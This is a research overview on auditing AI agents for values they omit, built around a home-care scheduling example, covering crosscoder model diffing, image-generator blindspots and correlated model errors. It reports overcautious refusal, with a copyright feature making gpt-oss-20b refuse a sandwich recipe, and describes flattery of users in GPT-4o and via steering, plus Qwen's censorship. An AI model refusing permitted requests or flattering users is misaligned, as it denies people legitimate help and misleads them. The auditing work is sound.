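The wishes of the people affected determine what counts as an omission, so those wishes should also determine what belongs on the list. But other people often write the lists. Of the 53 experts who wrote MoReBench's rubrics, 83 per cent came from the United States, Britain or Canada and 74 per cent were men, and their average age was 39. This doesn't make their criteria wrong, but few of them are likely to have depended on a carer's visits for conversation. Yu and colleagues note that training mostly on English text can skew a model towards Western values.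 A model and a list with the same background can agree closely and miss the same concerns.

People also disagree about whether some items belong on the list. Suppose testing shows that an agent gives no weight to authority within a family. One client, whose eldest brother decides about the whole family's care, would want the agent to consult him. Her neighbour would be furious if anyone asked her brother. The agent's behaviour is therefore an omission for the client but correct for her neighbour. No test of the model can show which applies to a particular person, so the service would have to ask each client.

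It is safer to combine the lists and keep any item that some of the people affected care about, even if most of them don't, than to vote on which items to include. Russo and colleagues found that models already tend to approximate the majority's opinion and overlook the rest, so a checklist without minority concerns would miss the most likely omissions. Testing an extra item takes little effort, and the manager can decide with the clients afterwards which null results need repair.

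## Comparison with reference models and reference data

Comparing the agent with another model can sometimes identify a consideration that is missing from everyone's checklists, whereas capture–recapture can only estimate how many are missing. Suppose the home-care service still has last year's planning agent, which gave Mrs Pruitt forty minutes every morning. A researcher who has never thought about loneliness gives both agents the same records and looks for details that change the old agent's plans but not the new agent's. She finds the line "widowed, lives alone", and so discovers the omission even though loneliness wasn't on her checklist.

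Researchers can make the same comparison inside the networks, a method they call *model diffing*. This turns a search for something missing from the new agent into a search for something present in the old one, and interpretability tools are much better at finding what is present.

### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each agent wouldn't work well, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can share as few as 30 per cent of their features, so a difference between the autoencoders might not be a difference between the agents. *Crosscoders*, which Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced in 2024, reduce this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models.

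The researcher runs the same text through the old and new agents and records the activations at a middle layer of each. At each point in the text, the crosscoder turns the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Every feature has two directions, one for each agent. To reconstruct an agent's activations, the crosscoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction for that agent and adds up the results. Training adjusts the strengths and directions until both reconstructions are close to the originals.

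Suppose one feature responds to "widowed in March" and "no visitors". If both agents represent this concept in the same places, the feature needs a direction of nonzero length for each agent. If only the old agent represents it, the new agent's direction can shrink to zero, because it doesn't help reconstruct anything.

The usual measure of exclusivity is the length of the feature's direction in one model, here the old agent, divided by the sum of its lengths in both. A value near 1 indicates that the feature is exclusive to the old agent, and a value near 0 that it is exclusive to the new one. Lengths of 0.9 in the old agent and 0.1 in the new one give a value of 0.9, and equal lengths give 0.5.

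### Features that only look exclusive

This measure can be badly misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B: the *base* model, which is a plain text predictor, and the chat assistant that Google made from it. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low with a penalty equal to each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its two directions. The paper showed that this penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

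One way a concept shared by both models can look exclusive to the chat model is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and training minimises a loss equal to the squared error plus the length of each direction. For the chat model, a direction of length 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is lower than the loss of 1 from leaving the concept out. For the base model, leaving it out gives a loss of 0.16, while even a direction of length 0.1 gives 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. The loss is lowest when the concept is dropped from the base model altogether, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

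The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the dictionary splits one shared concept into separate features. A shared feature with strength 3 and directions of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 3 × 2 = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept each have a penalty of 3, so the total is the same and the penalty does not discourage the split.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only direction was needed to account for the base model's activations, and divided that by the amount needed for the chat model's. This ratio is 0.4 in the shrinkage example but would be near zero for a feature that really was exclusive to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features in the early type of crosscoder failed this kind of check.

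They dropped the penalty and used *BatchTopK*, a rule that keeps only the strongest features, an average of about 100 at each point in the text. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes useful directions to zero, and splitting a concept wastes one of the limited places. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as chat-only passed the check. Several were easy to interpret, such as one that responded when the user stated something false and another to questions about the model's own feelings.

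Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered to the chat model's predictions. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Over the first nine tokens scored in each reply, the more exclusive half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the less exclusive half closed 6 per cent. In the early type of crosscoder, the exclusivity measure couldn't pick out the features that mattered.

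If complete shrinkage dropped loneliness from the new agent's side of the dictionary, this false exclusive would lead an auditor to report the concept as missing when the agent had a faint version of it. The report would still be a useful lead, since a faint concept may have too little effect on the rota. But she would waste effort if she tried to teach the agent what loneliness is.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, classifying a feature as shared when only one model has it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary network with a *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each input through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common. This alone doesn't show that the features were misclassified, because separately trained networks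 need not represent the same concept in the same direction. But such an error would be worse for an auditor than a false exclusive, since it would hide a real omission.

### Comparing models from different developers

Until recently, published crosscoder studies had compared only a base model with a version trained further. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different designs from different companies. Such models can split text differently. For example, one may keep "1989" as a single piece while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers matched the stretches of text across the two models and used the activations at the last piece of each stretch, which worked for more than 99 per cent of their sample texts.

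Jiralerspong and Bricken also changed the crosscoder. A standard one favours shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. Even the 500 features most exclusive to Meta's Llama in their comparison had an average score of 0.89 rather than 1, so they still played a small part in rebuilding the other model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Of 131,072 features, 6,554 could help rebuild only one model's activations, another 6,554 could help rebuild only the other's, and the rest could help rebuild both.

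The researchers first tested the design on artificial data. They invented 2,048 concepts, each a random direction, and generated activations for two imaginary models. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked, and they applied a random transformation to the second model's activations to imitate a different architecture. Because they had planted these omissions themselves, they could count how many the crosscoder found.

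All the designs that Jiralerspong and Bricken tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the dedicated design, which also recovered more of the exclusive concepts. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which they think is the usual situation with real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it put in one model's reserved part, and others matched no concept. They consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety work, because an auditor can check a spurious feature later but would never see a missed one.

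They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. To check that the shared part of the dictionary linked the two models, they took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it through the shared features. The translated direction made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way.

The part reserved for Qwen contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The part reserved for Llama contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made Llama assert American superiority. Neither feature had much effect when the researchers transferred it to the other model. A standard crosscoder found only a single broad, less exclusive version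 of the Chinese feature.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features like these. They had not expected the feature controlling copyright refusals that they found in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when they compared it with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Strengthening this feature made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich on copyright grounds. Nobody had listed copyright as something to look for, so this is a small demonstration that a comparison can reveal a topic that was not specified in advance.

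The method isn't reliable enough to use alone. When the researchers retrained the crosscoder from different random starting values, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, but the American feature and some narrower Chinese ones appeared in only some runs. Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder to produce candidates and then testing each candidate with another method.

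### Reading the other model's features

An auditor checking a model for a bad concern reads the features exclusive to that model, but to find a missing concern she reads the features exclusive to the reference model. If the home-care service compared its new agent with the old one, a worrying feature for independence scores might appear among those exclusive to the new agent, but the loneliness feature that the new agent lacks would be on the old agent's list.

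Reading 6,554 features at two minutes each would take about 220 hours, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude Opus 4.1 describe every feature and flag the ones related to harm, such as censorship, deception or dangerous advice. That filter would discard a feature that represents clients who have nobody to talk to, because it isn't harmful. An auditor looking for omissions would instead need to flag the features that people would be sorry to lose.

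A feature exclusive to the reference model also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama presumably has the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen has a particular direction for it that affects behaviour and has no simple counterpart in Llama. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in different places. If the old agent represented loneliness while planning rotas and the new one only while writing essays, the dictionary might well contain a feature exclusive to the old agent, even though both have the concept.

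A shared feature also doesn't show that both models have the concern. Both agents might represent Mrs Pruitt's loneliness equally strongly at the middle layer, where the crosscoder reads them, while the later layers of the new agent don't use it. The two directions would be the same length, so the feature would score 0.5 and the auditor would pass over it. She also has to run tests like the one about the absent neighbour on both agents and compare the effects.

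Comparing effects also solves much of the earlier problem that a list of everything an agent ignores would be too long to read. Suppose the service's records contain 300 kinds of entry. The researcher deletes each kind in turn from 400 records and has both agents plan again, with these results:

| Deleting this kind of entry changes the plans of | Kinds of entry |
|---|---|
| neither agent | 260 |
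| both agents | 28 |
| the old agent only | 9 |
| the new agent only | 3 |

A reference lets her start with the nine entries that used to matter, instead of reading through all 269 that the new agent ignores, including the colour of the carers' cars. About a dozen of the 260 irrelevant entries would also be flagged by chance, but repeating the test would remove most of those. In total, this would take 240,000 planning runs, which is a lot for a care service but perhaps not for the company that sells it the agent.

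### Generated images against real ones

The reference can also be data. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares image generators with real photographs. It defines a conceptual blindspot as something in the training data that the model leaves out of its images or gets wrong.

They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, the collection of web images on which companies had trained the generators, and had a generator produce an image from each caption. They then passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 32,000 concepts. To keep these concepts stable across training runs, they required each one to be a weighted average of real examples.

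For each concept, they calculated the average strength in the generated images minus the average strength in the real ones, and converted the difference *d* into a score between 0 and 1:

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the concept is equally strong in both sets, *d* is 0 and δ is 0.5. The researchers called a concept *suppressed* if δ was below 0.1 (*d* below about −2.2) and *exaggerated* if δ was above 0.9 (*d* above about +2.2). If bird feeders had an average strength of 3.0 in the real images and 0.5 in the generated ones, *d* would be −2.5 and δ would be 0.08, so the concept would be suppressed.

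Bohacek and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. In all four generators, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side, so they tended to suppress concepts more than exaggerate them. The skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Rare concepts tended to have the biggest discrepancies.

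The generators shared some blindspots but not others. Across the 32,000 concepts, the scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew correctly, so comparing it with any of them would have exposed the omission. But all four failed to draw plain white space on documents even when the caption asked for it. Comparing the generators with one another would not have revealed this shared failure, which the researchers found only because they had real images.

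The method also doesn't need access to the generators' internals, so an auditor could use it on a system that she can only query. But it can find only concepts that DINOv2 and the dictionary represent, and Bohacek and colleagues note that 10,000 images may not cover the rarest ones. The formula can also miss concepts because strengths can't fall below zero. A concept whose average strength in the real images is below 2.2 can't score under 0.1, even if the generator never draws it. Anyone adapting the score to considerations that come up only occasionally should average over the cases where they apply.

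### What could stand in for the photographs

To adapt this study to values, a researcher would need a large collection of cases showing which considerations should affect a decision. For home care, she might collect 10,000 client records, along with the plans that experienced coordinators drew up and their notes explaining why. She would have the agent write plans and notes for the same clients, and another model would measure how strongly each consideration appears in the two sets. A consideration that appears less strongly in the agent's set might be missing from its values.

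Photographs and plans are different kinds of evidence. A photograph of a bird feeder proves that bird feeders exist, so an image generator that never draws one is leaving out something real. A plan that ignores companionship doesn't prove that companionship shouldn't count, because the coordinator may have been tired or short of money, or may have overlooked it as the agent did. The reference collection should therefore contain only plans that clients approved after living with them, which would be much harder to assemble.

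*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of moral judgements, shows what human reference data can add. People and seven language models judged 500 short cases and chose reasons for many of their judgements from a fixed list. Three people judged each case. The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

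Their reasons matched much less well. The researchers measured the overlap as the number of reasons two judges both chose divided by the number either chose, so a person who chose harm and promise-keeping would have an overlap of one third with a model that chose harm and respect. For everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.69 between two of the strongest models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. In cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other reason (27 per cent of their choices), and the models chose it far less often.

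Promise-keeping may therefore be a concern that is weak in all these models, and comparing them only with one another would probably have missed it. The evidence is thin because only five people took part, all from a similar Central European background. The study also measured the reasons the models gave, not what influenced their verdicts. A paired test could settle whether a promise affects the verdict, using two versions of Mrs Pruitt's record that differ only in whether the service promised her the same carer until Christmas.

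### Choosing a reference

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Concerns that later training weakened or removed | Anything missing from the original training text |
| An earlier version of the assistant | Concerns that the latest update removed | Concerns that no version ever had |
| Another developer's model | Effects of a company's own data and rules | Gaps that developers have in common |
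| People's choices and reasons | Considerations that models tend to miss together | Whatever the people overlooked too |

The base model is an obvious choice because it differs from the assistant only through the developer's later training, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their crosscoder had trouble in preliminary tests of this kind. Minder and colleagues had more success, but they concentrated on features that the chat model gained and left the base-only features largely unexplored. An auditor would want these features because they would include any concern that the developer's training removed. A base model also has no settled behaviour as a planner, so its effects are harder to compare than its concepts.

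An earlier version is better for comparing effects, because both versions do the same job. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison with the previous version could have caught the flattery before release. The home-care service could keep last year's agent for comparison and rerun the tests after every update. This would catch an update that removed the agent's concern for loneliness, if last year's agent had that concern.

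*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between developers in how their models weighed the moral foundations. But most of the models put more weight than people do on care and fairness, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Comparing one company's model with another's could therefore reveal where the first is unusual, but it would probably not reveal the ways in which most models differ from people.

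People provide more variety than models do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, nine of the ten values people mentioned most often were also among the models' top ten, so the difference lay mainly in the less common values. The difference was largest in dilemmas where people disagreed. This suggests using people's reasons as the reference mainly for hard cases, where a model's usual values are least likely to be enough. Zhu and Lazar found that philosophers and models each raised points the other had left out, which is a reason to use both kinds of reference.

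### Omissions that models share

The main objection to comparing models is that they learn from much the same text and receive similar training, so they may lack the same concerns. Nobody has directly measured how often this happens, but there is a good deal of evidence about how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different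 companies and had different designs.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 among 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme cases. For models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. Its 17 models carried about as much information as three independent ones.

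Suppose the audited model and the reference model each omit 10 per cent of the considerations that people want, and let *r* be the correlation between their omissions. When the audited model omits a consideration, the reference model also omits it with probability 0.1 + 0.9*r*. Comparing the two models therefore reveals a fraction 0.9 × (1 − *r*) of the audited model's omissions.

| Correlation between omissions | Example of errors with about this correlation | Share of omissions that the reference exposes |
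|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent models | 90% |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters | 72% |
| 0.53 | Image models from different families | 42% |
| 0.77 | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 21% |

The correlations in the table come from mistakes about facts and forecasts, and the concerns that models omit might overlap more or less than those mistakes do. Still, the table suggests that the best reference is a model very different from the one being tested, even if it isn't a very good one. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, an older model from another company, or one trained on an unusual collection of text, might expose more omissions than the current market leader.

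Some recent work questions how much of the similarity is real. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if they lacked the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from a single small model. After Ali corrected for this, little shared structure remained. Multiple-choice tests can therefore mislead, since two models that both guess C will seem to share a misconception. But a preference found mainly in one model can't explain the agreement among 71, and forecasts don't involve answer letters.

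Studies of open-ended writing have a similar weakness. An earlier paper described models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because their responses were so alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so a narrow range of answers doesn't always mean that a model can't produce others.

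*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. Each possible response expressed one of ten values from Schwartz's theory. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value and compared the resulting profiles. The correlation between every pair of models was between 0.99 and 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

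There are three reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that one model is almost useless as a reference for another. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so individual profiles contain far more chance variation than those of models that answered thousands. The average profile of the 47 people had a correlation of 0.99 with the models, so the models may be close to the average person, in which case they might not be missing anything that most people care about. And ten broad values are too coarse to show whether a model considers loneliness. The result does support using individual people as references, and not just their average, when the concern belongs to a minority.

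An auditor with several reference models should collect every consideration that affects any of them, even if only one responds to it, rather than take a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions. The auditor's list will be longer than one made by majority vote and will contain more mistakes.

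### Which model is right

A comparison shows that two models differ, but not which one people would prefer. By this method, Llama "lacks" the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and Qwen "lacks" the one for American exceptionalism, but few users would want either added. The copyright feature is harder to judge. A novelist might say that the DeepSeek model is missing a concern for authors' rights, while a student asking for a sandwich recipe might prefer the model without it.

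Human reference data has the same problem. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority's verdict as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth. In one of their cases, a man thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three human judges found this reasonable, but the strongest models did not. The models may be missing a sense of the small favours that people in business owe each other, or the judges may have been too generous to the salesman.

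The same is true of the nine entries that affected only the old home-care agent. One might be "lives alone", which most clients would want the new agent to consider. Another might be "telephones the office often", if the old agent had learned to give longer visits to clients who complained. Mrs Pruitt never complains, so she lost time because of that entry and would be worse off if the service restored it. The manager could show all nine to clients and their families and ask which ones should count.
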